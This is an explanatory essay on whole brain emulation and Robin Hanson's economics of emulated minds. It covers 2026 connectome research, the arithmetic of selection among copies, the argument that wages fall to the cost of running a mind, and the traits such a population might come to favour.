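# Competition among emulated minds and the loss of human traits

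## What an emulated mind is and how selection would act on it

An emulated mind, or emulation, is software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. The proposed method of making one is called whole brain emulation, and older writings call the result an "upload". Nobody has emulated a human. In 2026 a company claimed to have emulated a fruit fly, but the claim does not hold up well.

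An emulation would be software, so anyone with enough hardware could copy it, and each copy would start with the memories, skills and temperament of the original. The technology does not exist yet, but since the early 1990s a small group of writers has asked how a population of emulations would change over time. Their argument uses arithmetic that biologists have used for about a century. If some emulations leave many more copies than others, most of the population will eventually descend from them, and the traits that led to the extra copying will become normal. Those traits might include liking to work all day or not minding being switched off. Things that most people count as part of human life, such as play, the fear of death or the feeling of having a body, could dwindle without anyone deciding to get rid of them.

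### From a brain to a program

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) gave an early and plain account of the method. Researchers would take a brain apart and record each small unit (a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells), its state and its connections. They would then model how each kind of unit changes when its neighbours act on it, connect the unit models according to the scan, and run the result on a computer. If the unit models are good enough, the program should respond to a given input much as the original brain would.

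Brain emulation can succeed without anyone understanding how thinking works. Hanson compared it to porting a program, since someone who knows both programming languages can translate the code line by line without knowing what it is for. He expected good enough unit models to exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are local and finite, and because brain states stay stable under small disturbances. This argument can't be used to estimate how long it will take to find such models, and Hanson allowed that they may be hard to find.

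Present scanning methods destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software then traces the wiring, and people correct its errors to produce a wiring map called a connectome. Electron microscope images reveal little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how readily a cell fires, so a connectome alone leaves much of the second step undone.

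Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation. Both match a brain's outputs, but an emulation does so by reproducing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, while a simulation can use any means. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary, which might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that is missing from the diary, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

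### Where the technology stood in late 2026

The largest complete connectome is that of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it that September in *A connectomics milestone*. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and covers the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many, and the two Google researchers wrote that modelling a human brain "remains out of reach".

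The mouse falls in between, with some 70 million neurons. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons. The largest such piece of human brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a larger model, a mouse cortex of nearly 10 million neurons simulated on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its builders worked from general atlases of cell types and connections, so it does not copy the cortex of any one mouse.

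The fly claim came from Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, published on 8 March 2026, chief executive Andregg (2026) called the company's program "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but did not explain what the percentage measured. The accompanying video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside a flickering brain. Andregg thanked Hanson as one of the company's advisers.

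Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave the details two days later. The engineers had combined published parts: a model of the fly's central brain with about 140,000 much simplified neurons, a model of its visual system, and a simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program read the activity of a few hand-chosen descending neurons, the cells that carry commands out of the brain, and converted it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies then turned these instructions into movement. The brain model does not learn, and Andregg conceded that the fly cannot form long-term memories.

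The demonstration showed that a brain model connected in a loop with a body can choose among a few ready-made behaviours. Critics doubted that it even showed the brain model was useful. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay in the newsletter Preserving Hope, points out that about 15,000 neurons in a living fly's nerve cord translate such commands into leg movements, and the model includes none of them. It adds that a short script ("if dust, groom; if sugar, feed") would have produced much the same video. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, a University of Washington team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained the combination until it walked. Lifelike walking is therefore poor evidence that the right brain is controlling the body. In the same article, Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering,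 accepted that the company's creation is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

Two preprints from the autumn examine the question more carefully. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran 172,433 units from a female fly's brain and nerve cord in a simulated body, without fitting anything to the task. Their simulated flies reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of walled arenas, but only 18% when the researchers shuffled each neuron's partners while keeping its number of connections. The Eon demonstration lacked this control. The result is less impressive than it looks, though, because a hand-written rule chose which way to turn from the difference in smell between left and right, and the network supplied only a single number for how attractive the smell was. In a smaller test with three sources, the shuffled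 fly found 0.1 of them on average, but 2.55 when the researchers fixed the attractiveness number by hand near its normal value.

Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt this loop in *The cyborg fly* and reached the same diagnosis. He also ran a male and a female connectome in bodies with several kinds of artificial muscle. The simulated flies extended the proboscis in response to sugar and resisted a push with their legs, and both reflexes depended on the wiring. But the flies never held themselves upright or coordinated six legs, and they could not fly stably without engineered help. Minnick and colleagues note that their model omits electrical synapses, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and the brain activity that occurs without a stimulus. An emulation of a person would presumably need all of these.

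Forecasts depend on how much weight one gives to mapping. The Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated in 2023 that a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay whose author spent a year studying the subject, lowers this to about five years and $100 million because of cheaper imaging and automatic tracing, and describes a human emulation as plausible within a few decades. The worm *C. elegans* gives reason for caution. A wiring diagram of its 300 or so neurons was published in 1986, but the best models still reproduce only some of its behaviours. Another approach is to train a model on recordings. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists at Stanford plan to spend five years collecting data to train a model of the human brain, and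 doubts remain about whether this is feasible or useful. Unless that model reproduced the brain's internal causes, it would be a simulation in the sense above, and the arguments about copied people require more than that.

### What copying makes possible

Hanson starts from the idea that a program's state can be copied from one machine to another. If someone does emulate a mind, copying it would create two identical minds, which would then diverge as their experiences differ. A saved state is also a backup. If the running version is destroyed, its owner can start the latest saved one, and Hanson thought this would give near immortality to those who could afford it.

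An emulated mind's speed depends on the hardware it runs on. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, notes that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of thinking time each year. Hanson worked through a more extreme case, in which emulations have bodies 7 millimetres tall and live about 260 times faster than people do.

The difference from humans that matters most for selection is that a copied mind needs no childhood. Sotala compares copying a mind with raising a human worker, which takes nine months of gestation and two or three decades before most productive work begins, and costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over the first 18 years in the United States. A copy of a contract lawyer can do the same work immediately, for the price of the hardware it runs on. Training a mind for a new trade is still expensive, but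 it only has to happen once, and the trained mind can then be sold much like software.

Sotala, following the researcher Carl Shulman, describes saving a mind while it is rested and keen, running it until it tires, then deleting it and starting again from the saved state. An emulation could also make thousands of copies of itself, alter each one slightly, test them for a long time and keep only those that improved. Hanson suspected that minds might wear out after a few hundred or thousand years of experience, in which case owners would return to an earlier saved copy.

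### The arithmetic of selection

Selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies come to make up more of a population. It requires that members of the population differ, that descendants resemble their parents in the traits that differ, and that those differences affect how many descendants each member leaves. Animals meet these conditions through genes, but selection does not require genes.

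Emulations would meet the condition of inheritance better than any animal does. A copy would inherit everything from the original, including education and recent memories, while a child inherits only half of each parent's genes. Differences would come from the variety of people scanned, from experience after copying, and from deliberate alteration. To illustrate unequal reproduction, Hanson describes a lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy would find its life worth living. Most of her colleagues may refuse on those terms. If nobody stops her, her copies could become a large fraction of all contract lawyers, working for wages her colleagues would not accept.

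Biologists summarise the outcome in one rule. Call the number of copies a variant leaves per round its fitness, *w*, and the average over the whole population *w̄*. If the variant's share now is *p*, its share after one round is

*p* × *w* / *w̄*

Suppose a variant starts as one emulation in a million and leaves 1.1 copies for every copy a rival leaves. At first almost every emulation is a rival, so the average number of copies per emulation is close to a rival's, and the variant's share of the population grows by almost 10% a round. By the time the variant makes up half the population, the average has risen to 1.05 times a rival's, and its share grows by less than 5% a round. The ratio of variants to rivals is easier to follow because the average cancels out, so the ratio multiplies by 1.1 each round. It reaches one to one when 1.1ⁿ = 1,000,000, so *n* = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.1), or about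 145 rounds.

At 28 years to a generation, the 145 generations the variant needs to reach half the population would take humans about 4,000 years. Hanson gave this slowness as the reason Darwinian change has mattered little in recent history, since the last few centuries span only a dozen or so generations and the world changes too fast for selection to catch up. Emulated minds copied once a week would go through 145 rounds in two years and nine months. The variant would be rare for most of that time. It would still be below one in a thousand after 72 weeks and at about 9% after 121, then reach half in another 24. The time needed also depends heavily on the size of the advantage. With an advantage of 1% instead of 10%, the variant would need nearly 1,400 rounds, or about 27 years of weekly copying. If it left twice as many copies as its rivals, it would need 20 rounds.

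The weekly round is only an illustration. Hanson thought the population could grow at most as fast as factories made new brains and bodies, if someone paid and no one forbade it. The rule works equally well when hardware is fixed and each new copy replaces an old one. A more serious weakness of the example is the constant 10%. Once a clan of identical lawyers fills its trade, the next copy may earn less, and Hanson expected lack of variety to put large families of copies at a disadvantage in creative work. If a variant's advantage shrinks as the variant spreads, the result can be a stable mixture instead of a takeover.

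The rule also doesn't determine which traits win. On Hanson's view, selection shaped the human taste for leisure, friendship and adventure to suit the conditions in which our ancestors lived. In new conditions, each taste would persist if it helped its owner leave copies, or at least did not hinder this, and would fade otherwise. Most of the disagreement between writers on this subject is about whether play or the fear of death would meet that condition among emulations.

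### People, alterations and societies

They also disagree about what selection would act on. The simplest possibility is that it acts only on differences among the people who agreed to be scanned. This can happen quickly. If a thousand people start with equal numbers of copies, and one person's copies multiply 10% faster than all the others, that person's copies make up half the population after about 73 rounds. But exact copying adds no new differences, so selection eventually runs out of them, and the winner is still a copy of a human being, if an unusual one. Hanson's economy of copied workers, in which wages fall towards the cost of running a mind, mostly involves this limited kind of selection.

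If owners can edit a mind, or cut out parts and buy replacements, selection can act on those edits, and the result may be unlike anyone who has ever lived. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined minds that give up the simulated body, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined minds that hand over so many functions to outside modules that perhaps nobody conscious remains. Both scenarios require that emulations can be usefully altered, which is far from obvious, since people could make an emulation without understanding how it works.

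Finally, whole groups can grow at different rates. Shulman describes groups of copies whose members accept deletion for the sake of the rest. These groups compete as units, as do the societies in Hanson's later work on the race to settle space. Selection is probably slower at this level, because a society takes longer to double than a program takes to copy. Still, a society whose members all agreed to keep their leisure, and did so, could be outgrown by a neighbour with no such agreement.

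## Hanson's em economy: why copying drives wages down to the cost of running a mind

Hanson's economy of copied workers leaves the minds themselves almost unaltered. Companies scan some people and run copies that do the work the originals used to do. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson argued that the copies' pay would keep falling until it roughly covered the hardware, energy and support that an emulation needs to keep running. Economists call this a subsistence wage. He extended the argument to a whole society in *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), where he calls emulations "ems".

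### The contract lawyer

The 1994 essay uses the example of its emulated contract lawyer, who agrees to be copied whenever the copy would find its life worth living, to work out how copying affects wages. To keep the case simple, Hanson supposes that someone else offers to pay for the copy and that the lawyer doesn't care either way about having more people like herself around. She would keep her spouse, job and paintings, and the copy would start without them. The copy could earn a lawyer's wage, so she would agree if that wage, plus interest on any savings the copy starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

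A lack of savings wouldn't stop the copying. If the wage is far enough above the minimum, a lender can advance the price of a new brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan and still be glad to exist. The lawyer's feelings about copies, which probably include some pleasure in the company and some worry about the competition, wouldn't stop it either. They would raise or lower the income at which she is willing to copy herself, but she would keep making copies as long as the wage stayed above it.

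It would hardly matter if most lawyers rejected this reasoning. Suppose a town has 100 emulated lawyers who each earn $150,000. Ninety-five would never agree to a copy, and five would agree at any wage above $20,000. If they were ordinary people, the five could fill only five jobs and the others could ignore them. Since the five can copy themselves, they can fill every job in town, and each has a reason to keep copying until the wage nears $20,000. By then there are more lawyers than before, most of the original 100 have lost their work, and nearly all the lawyers are copies of a few people. Hanson's condition is that the willing lawyers must be too numerous to conspire to keep wages up. A single willing lawyer might do better to stop copying while the wage was still high.

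Wages would take time to fall. People learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues, and at first those colleagues would be ordinary humans, so an emulated lawyer who thinks much faster than they do would gain little from the extra speed. Janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers because the first emulations would lack good bodies. But copies would also move into trades in which no emulated person has any training. Hanson expects investors to lend a copy the money to learn a trade if the trade pays more than the lowest pay the copy would accept plus the cost of training.

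Wages could stop falling if people refused to be copied for so little. Few people today who would make productive emulations would work for a bare living, and copying would stop if nobody capable thought a copy worth making at the going wage. Hanson doubted that this barrier would last, because each drop in the wage leaves more of the copying to people who will accept even less. The firmer limit is the point where a further cut in an emulation's living standard would reduce its output so much that it couldn't afford even the lower standard. Even then, he did not expect emulations to be as poor as possible. A line of copies that multiplied recklessly would grow for a while and then lose ground to a line that set aside some money for skills, or for whatever rest made its members productive.

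The wage here means pay per piece of work, not per hour. A mind that runs twice as fast earns twice as much per hour and, Hanson estimates, needs hardware that costs about twice as much.

### How many people it takes

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a formula for em wages while he was writing the book. Pay in any job falls to the sum of three amounts: the cost of renting and running enough hardware for one em, the cost of training an em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

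In a large trade, the training cost per copy almost disappears. If training a tax accountant costs as much as running one for ten years, and 10,000 copies share the bill, each copy's share is about nine hours of running cost. The markup from limited competition is harder to eliminate. Suppose one person is three times as good at a job as anyone else who has been scanned. Her copies can charge almost three times the running cost before employers would do better to hire the runner-up. Her advantage shrinks as more people are scanned, because someone nearly as good will eventually turn up.

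In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to lie within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have 1,000 useful "tweaks" (small adjustments to a mind that leave its organisation alone). These are round numbers, and they depend on how much the most talented people differ in ability. A thousand is a tiny fraction of eight billion, so reluctance among nearly everyone would not keep wages up.

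Wage gaps would shrink too, though wages would still reflect the cost of training. Employers today pay extra for clever or healthy workers because such people are scarce, but copies of the best lawyer could be as plentiful as copies of the worst. In a passage that Econlib reprinted, Hanson concludes that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do, since lawyers would no longer cost much more than janitors.

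Hanson calls the result Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall close to subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote the Econlib review, considers Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological humans over the last few centuries but thinks it would hold once people can copy minds like software. The difference is how fast workers can multiply. For several generations, machines have multiplied faster than the people who use them, and wages have risen. If factories could also make workers, wages would lose that protection.

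Ems living at subsistence would not go hungry, fall ill or feel pain, and a luxurious virtual house would cost very little compared with running their brains. Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, by Peter McCluskey, points out that ems could as easily be described as rich people with high living expenses as poor people.

### A worked example

Suppose that emulated workers start out earning 50 times what it costs to run them, that the stock of buildings, machines and other capital stays fixed, and that the wage falls as the number of workers to the power 0.4. If *N* is the number of workers compared with the start, then

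wage = 50 × *N*^(−0.4), in multiples of the running cost

The exponent comes from a standard textbook model of production in which owners of capital receive 40% of all income and workers receive 60%. Each doubling of the workforce cuts the wage by about 24%. The wage reaches the running cost when *N*^0.4 = 50, so *N* = 50^2.5, or about 17,700, which takes just over 14 doublings. Pay per copy is then a fiftieth of what it was, but total pay (workers times wage) has risen by a factor of 17,700 / 50, or about 350. A labour force of 3 billion would have grown to about 53 trillion.

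The outcome depends heavily on where copying stops. McCluskey complained that the book leaves unclear whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%, and thought the difference important. In a reply under his review, a commenter who is apparently Hanson guesses that 10% would be typical. The table shows what these figures, and the book's factor of four, would mean in the example.

| Wage at which copying stops | Workers, compared with the start | Total pay, compared with the start |
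|---|---|---|
| 4 times running cost | 550 | 44 |
| 1.5 times running cost | 6,400 | 190 |
| 1.1 times running cost | 13,900 | 310 |
| Equal to running cost | 17,700 | 350 |

The factor of four would therefore make the population over 30 times smaller. The exponent also matters. If owners of capital received a third of income instead of 40%, the workforce would have to grow 125,000-fold before the wage fell to the running cost.

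Capital growth makes the economy bigger without making the workers richer, as long as copying can keep up. In this model the wage depends on how many workers share each unit of capital. If the capital stock doubles, the wage starts to rise, and it becomes profitable to make copies until the workforce has doubled too. Output and total pay double, but pay per copy returns to its earlier level. Better tools have the same effect. Cheaper hardware lowers the wage further, because the running cost sets the wage floor. If the running cost halves, the wage falls to a hundredth of its starting level, by which point the workforce has grown 100,000-fold.

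### How fast the economy would grow

Hanson expects the em economy to double in size every few weeks, compared with about every 15 years now. The first of his two grounds is the history of growth, which he sets out in a talk also titled *The Age of Em*. The economy of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years, that of farmers about every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Doubling became about 250 times faster in the first transition and 67 times faster in the second. A third speed-up in that range would cut the doubling time to between 3 and 12 weeks. But two transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and they don't guarantee a third.

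His other reason concerns factories. Hanson observes in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. The economy could already double every few months if factories could make everything they need, but workers are the one thing they can't make. Emulations would fill that gap, and so would any machine able to replace people on the job.

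This is a better argument than the historical one because it names a cause. But it measures output by value, and a shoe factory's earnings can buy a second factory only if builders, mines and chip plants expand at the same rate. The slowest-growing of these would limit overall growth, and Hanson accepts that the economy might eventually reach limits on energy or raw materials. He also writes that running ems at high speed would do little to raise the growth rate. The faster growth comes mainly from making labour as quickly as machines.

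The worked example can also produce fast growth. Capital stays fixed while output rises 350-fold, so each unit of capital earns 350 times as much. A starting return of 5% a year would rise to about 1,800%, and owners who reinvested everything would double their capital in about two weeks. The agreement with Hanson's figure is partly luck, since a starting wage of 20 times the running cost would give a doubling time of about eight weeks. The calculation also overstates growth, because an em's hardware is itself capital. A higher return would make the hardware more expensive to rent, which would raise the wage floor and stop copying sooner.

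Hanson has given looser estimates elsewhere. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting a transition of roughly a decade sometime in "the next few centuries", followed by doubling every few months or faster. The wage argument doesn't depend on these rates. If the economy doubled every five years and copying was still easy, pay would still fall to the cost of running a mind.

### Who gains and who loses

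At the start, biological humans own all the capital. In the example, the return on that capital rises about 350-fold while the wage falls 50-fold, so a person needs very little capital to end up richer. Someone who earns $60,000 a year in wages and $170 a year from investments would see her wage fall to $1,200 and her investment income rise to about $60,000, leaving her about as well off as before. Anyone with more invested would be richer, possibly by a very large factor. Someone with no investments would have only the $1,200, which is enough to run an em but not enough for a human to live on.

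A whole population could therefore gain enormously on average while many of its members starved. Hanson said in the talk that this could happen because many people own little besides their ability to work, and would run out of money without insurance or sharing arrangements. He expected different places to handle this differently, as they have in the past. His 1994 essay is more optimistic, arguing that most people who don't upload would get richer if they held a typical mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations, and if emulations spent enough of their wages repaying those loans. Lenders would need legal ways to enforce repayment, such as refusing credit to any family of copies with a member who had deliberately defaulted. People would also need to be able to sell part of their future wages in advance and invest the proceeds, which they mostly can't do.

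Hanson proposes a remedy in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias that covers machines of any kind. The scheme splits each unit of a broad fund of shares, bonds and property into two claims. One pays out if a defined event happens by a certain date, such as the share of people in the labour force falling from above 35% to below 10% within ten years, and the other pays out if it doesn't. Workers buy the first claim and investors buy the second. Hanson estimated that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year. He admitted that regulations may prevent the sale of such claims to workers, and that he had yet to persuade any of the people who say they worry about AI to pursue the idea. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that mass unemployment could damage a society in ways that a payout doesn't repair. Hanson replied that the damage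 would be smaller if more people had insurance.

The scheme, like the whole case for human gains, relies on ems respecting human property. Hanson compares humans to today's retirees. People don't kill retirees to take their savings, partly because that would threaten institutions that everyone else relies on. But retirees also vote, and most have children who care about them, whereas humans would be a tiny, unproductive minority in the em economy. Any security humans had might also be brief, since Hanson expects the em era to take only a year or two of calendar time and declines to predict what follows. Caplan complained in a further post on Econlib (2016) that biological humans get about 2% of the book, although they are the ones its readers care about.

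Emulations who refuse to be copied are in the same position as humans and need savings. Those who copy themselves heavily earn less per copy with each new copy, though their total earnings rise. Hanson doesn't count the lower pay as a loss from their point of view, since they have chosen many poorer copies over one richer self, much as parents accept the expense of children. In the book, he expects a larger share of world income to go to wages than now, but at subsistence nearly all of that money goes to hardware owners, power sellers and lenders.

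### Copying, regulation and competition

Hanson presents weak regulation as a starting point for analysis. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he said that supply and demand in a lightly regulated market is economists' standard reference for judging interventions, and that he wasn't saying there should be no interventions. He was much firmer about wages, saying that only "very draconian" intervention on a global scale could stop them from falling.

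The claim rests on competition between places. A government that set a high minimum wage for ems would raise its businesses' costs above those elsewhere and give firms good reason to run hidden copies. Hanson told io9 that if most countries were slow and cautious about the first ems, the em economy would flourish in the few places that moved faster, and those places would soon dominate the world. The permissive places would need access to chips, energy and customers. If the cautious countries controlled the supply of advanced chips and refused to trade, the em economy might stay small for a long time, although Hanson would say that they had only delayed it. He would rather tax copies than ban them.

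Competition among the ems is a more interesting weak point. Hanson's argument requires that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing. Yet his book describes about 1,000 families of copies that earn most of the wages, trust their own members more than we trust our families, negotiate pay as a unit and know all the other families well. A thousand sellers who know each other could form a cartel much more easily than a billion strangers could. Hanson does allow ems some power to restrain wage competition, though less than they would like. But any family outside the cartel could take over an entire trade in weeks, so the cartel would have to control who gets scanned as well as who gets hired.

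Hanson also expects a few ems to be "open source", meaning that anyone may copy them and put them to work. One capable open-source em in a trade would be enough to bring wages down close to the cost of hardware. Stolen copies could also lower wages, and Hanson expects most ems to fear theft because a stolen copy could be tortured or enslaved. Whether the law treats ems as citizens or as property makes little difference to wages, because an owner profits from a slave only by keeping the difference between what the slave produces and what the slave costs, and at subsistence that difference is close to zero.

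### Whether AI would come first

The argument so far assumes that an emulated person is the cheapest way to get human-level work done. If a program could do the lawyer's job on a tenth of the hardware, pay for legal work would fall to about a tenth of what it costs to run her. A new copy of her couldn't earn enough to pay for its hardware, and no one would lend it the money. Ordinary human workers would be no better off. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models machines in general and finds that they raise human wages while they mainly help people work, but can lower wages quickly once they mainly replace people. AI that could do only some of the work would increase the number of ems but not their pay, because anything that made their work more valuable would lead to more copies.

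Hanson was open about this premise. The 1994 essay starts from the possibility that AI turns out to be one of the hardest design problems there is, and a footnote cites his nine years of AI research as grounds for thinking so. *The Age of Em* assumes that when ems arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human ability. Hanson based this on an informal survey of researchers who had spent at least 20 years in some part of AI. When he asked how far their field had moved towards human ability in that time, they typically answered 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level. Hanson thinks emulation could arrive within about one century, when AI would be between a quarter and half of the way there. The survey was never strong evidence, because "distance to human level" has no agreed unit, he surveyed people he happened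 to ask, and they were describing progress before large language models. In 2016, McCluskey was already listing the assumption of slow AI progress among the book's most doubtful.

By late 2026 the premise looked much weaker. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long the tasks that a model can complete half the time would take a skilled person. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the estimate was about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, also reports that models now complete software work that takes professionals a full day. Over the same three years, the most advanced whole-brain models were of flies,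 and even those are disputed. Progress in AI and emulation can't be compared exactly, but AI is clearly far ahead.

This doesn't prove that AI will reach human level first. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where success is easy to check, and a model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to catch its failures. Wiblin's own organisation, 80,000 Hours, says the main disagreements over AI timelines remain because no clear evidence has settled them. Hanson would also object to the choice of measure. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?* he judges progress by who gets paid, and notes that the world pays far more for human workers than for machines, and least of all for AI. He says it will be time to worry when AI's share becomes large. This test reduces the risk of being misled by impressive demonstrations, which he says have appeared every decade since the 1950s and drew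 him into the field in 1983. But it would give a late warning, because firms take time to reorganise around a tool that already works.

In that answer, written when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, Hanson gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI. He was fairly sure it wouldn't come within 30 years and offered to bet on it. He also guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than language models to be the first route to human-level machine intelligence. His conversation on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution covered reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years, and why chess and routine benchmarks predict so little about AI's performance in the economy. The Foresight Institute lists a 2026 talk by Hanson in Puerto Rico under the book's title, *The Age of EM*.

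Even if Hanson is wrong that emulations will arrive before cheaper AI, a narrower claim holds. Where copying a capable worker is cheap and people are free to do it, pay for that kind of work falls towards the cost of running the copies, whatever the worker is made of. Emulations who arrived after cheaper AI could not earn a living. Someone would have to support them out of savings or affection, and the labour market would no longer determine which of them multiplied.

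## The people Hanson's economy would select

If copies of a few willing people fill most of the jobs in Hanson's economy, the character of the whole population depends on who those people are. Each copy needs hardware, and whoever pays for it will prefer some minds to others, so Hanson's account of what ems would be like depends on which traits lenders and employers would look for.

### How lenders would choose

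A lender who pays for a copy gets the money back only if the copy earns more than it costs to run and is willing to hand over the difference. In the 1994 essay, Hanson expected lenders to seek out the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", since they would be the most likely to repay. Falling wages would sort people in much the same way even if lenders were careless. Lenders with foresight would only speed this up, by rejecting unsuitable candidates before their lines fail.

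After this sorting, further change has to come from experience. Hanson thought it could go only as fast as people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Owners might try to speed it up with drugs or even torture, starting each trial from the same saved state. He didn't advocate this, and suspected that human values already vary enough to make it unnecessary. As evidence he cited identical twins, who differ more if they live together than if they grow up apart. He inferred that people with a double try to be different, and he expected a copy with a million doubles to try harder.

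The people who win this competition may not be the best suited to it. If scanning a person costs far more than copying one, or if hardware is so cheap that even the earliest emulations run very fast, latecomers may never match the experience and track record of the earliest emulations. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then fill almost every job. He also thought many of those first people might be cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival), if it were easier to get permission to dissect their brains. The character of the whole population would then depend a good deal on who happened to be available.

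### Which values would spread

Emulations can buy copies of themselves, so Hanson expected selection over many rounds of copying to favour whatever values bring a lineage the greatest long-term return on its investments. Such lineages would work for little, give up pleasures that don't pay for themselves, and accept the deletion of copies whose ventures fail. Shulman later made this acceptance of deletion central to his own scenario.

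Hanson expected the desire for children to be the hardest value to change. Early emulation technology would probably be unable to build a baby's brain or model how a child's brain develops. Even with better technology, children would be a poor investment, since adult copies could offer fresh perspectives for much less. Selection among emulations would therefore favour people who don't mind having no children. Hanson expected the opposite among biological humans. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged nine children per family for a century, and he thought that minorities like them could eventually dominate an ordinary human population.

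He took theoretical support from *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), in which the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart modelled natural selection acting on preferences in an economy whose population grows or shrinks with its resources. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that give the greatest biological fitness those resources allow, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. People also act as if they were maximising the sum of well-being per head over the present and all future generations, without discounting the future. They therefore save at the "golden rule" rate, which Collins, in *Natural selection and saving*, defines as the rate that maximises the steady level of consumption across generations.

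A simple example shows why selection would punish both spending and hoarding. Suppose each lineage lives off its own labour and capital, and capital earns 40% of income, as in the earlier wage example. In the standard textbook growth model, a lineage that saves a share *s* of its income ends up with steady consumption per head proportional to

(1 − *s*) × *s*^(2/3)

A lineage's long-run consumption is highest when its savings rate, *s*, is 0.4. A lineage that saves only 20% ends up consuming 16% less than this maximum, and one that saves 60% consumes about 13% less. If lineages turn consumption into descendants, the one that saves 40% will outgrow both.

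Hansson and Stuart's model depends heavily on the assumption that consumption corresponds to fitness, which Collins (2011) notes in *Consumption and fitness* is more plausible over the very long term. Among emulations, the link between wealth and descendants would be much tighter than it is among people, because anyone with money could order copies at a known price. But an emulation that spends money on its own comfort can't spend that money on copies. The model therefore gives stronger support to Hanson's claim that patient lineages would win than to any prediction about how well their members would live.

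Hanson concluded more broadly that, given enough generations, any species' values should come to favour the largest sustainable population. Europe's declining populations seem to contradict this, but he called them a temporary result of rapid change. He may be right, but his theory is very hard to test on humans if every mismatch can be called temporary. He continued to think highly of the paper, and in *Evolved Preferences* (Hanson 1997) he recommended it to readers wondering whether their descendants would want what they want.

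In a footnote to the 1994 essay, Hanson expected selection to favour lineages that value the logarithm of their gains over any short period. If a bet triples the stake half the time and loses it the other half, a lineage that stakes everything each round has average wealth that grows by 50% a round, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having anything left after ten rounds. A lineage that stakes a quarter of its wealth each round typically grows by about 6% a round, the highest rate for any fixed share. The successful lineages would gamble readily with small sums and protect most of their wealth.

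### The inhabitants of *The Age of Em*

Hanson's later book gives a much more detailed picture. In it, about 1,000 families of copies, which he calls clans, earn most of the wages. Each clan has a single name, such as "John". About one person in eight million would found such a clan, and Hanson compares ems to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

Most ems would be near the age at which people in their job are most productive, which Hanson puts at 50 or more subjective years. A copy of an experienced worker costs no more to run than a copy of a beginner. Ems whose minds had worn out would retire and run slowly, at very little cost. Children would be rare, and they would be rather like celebrities because a great many later copies would know the details of their lives.

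Ems would work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, much of it as short-lived copies. They would tend to be married, religious, clever, conscientious, agreeable, outgoing and even-tempered, and to get up early. Hanson also expects poverty to move their values towards those of traditional farmers, who cared more than we do about honour, order and hierarchy and less about travel, leisure and variety. But he expects ems to keep the looser attitudes to sex that he associates with foragers.

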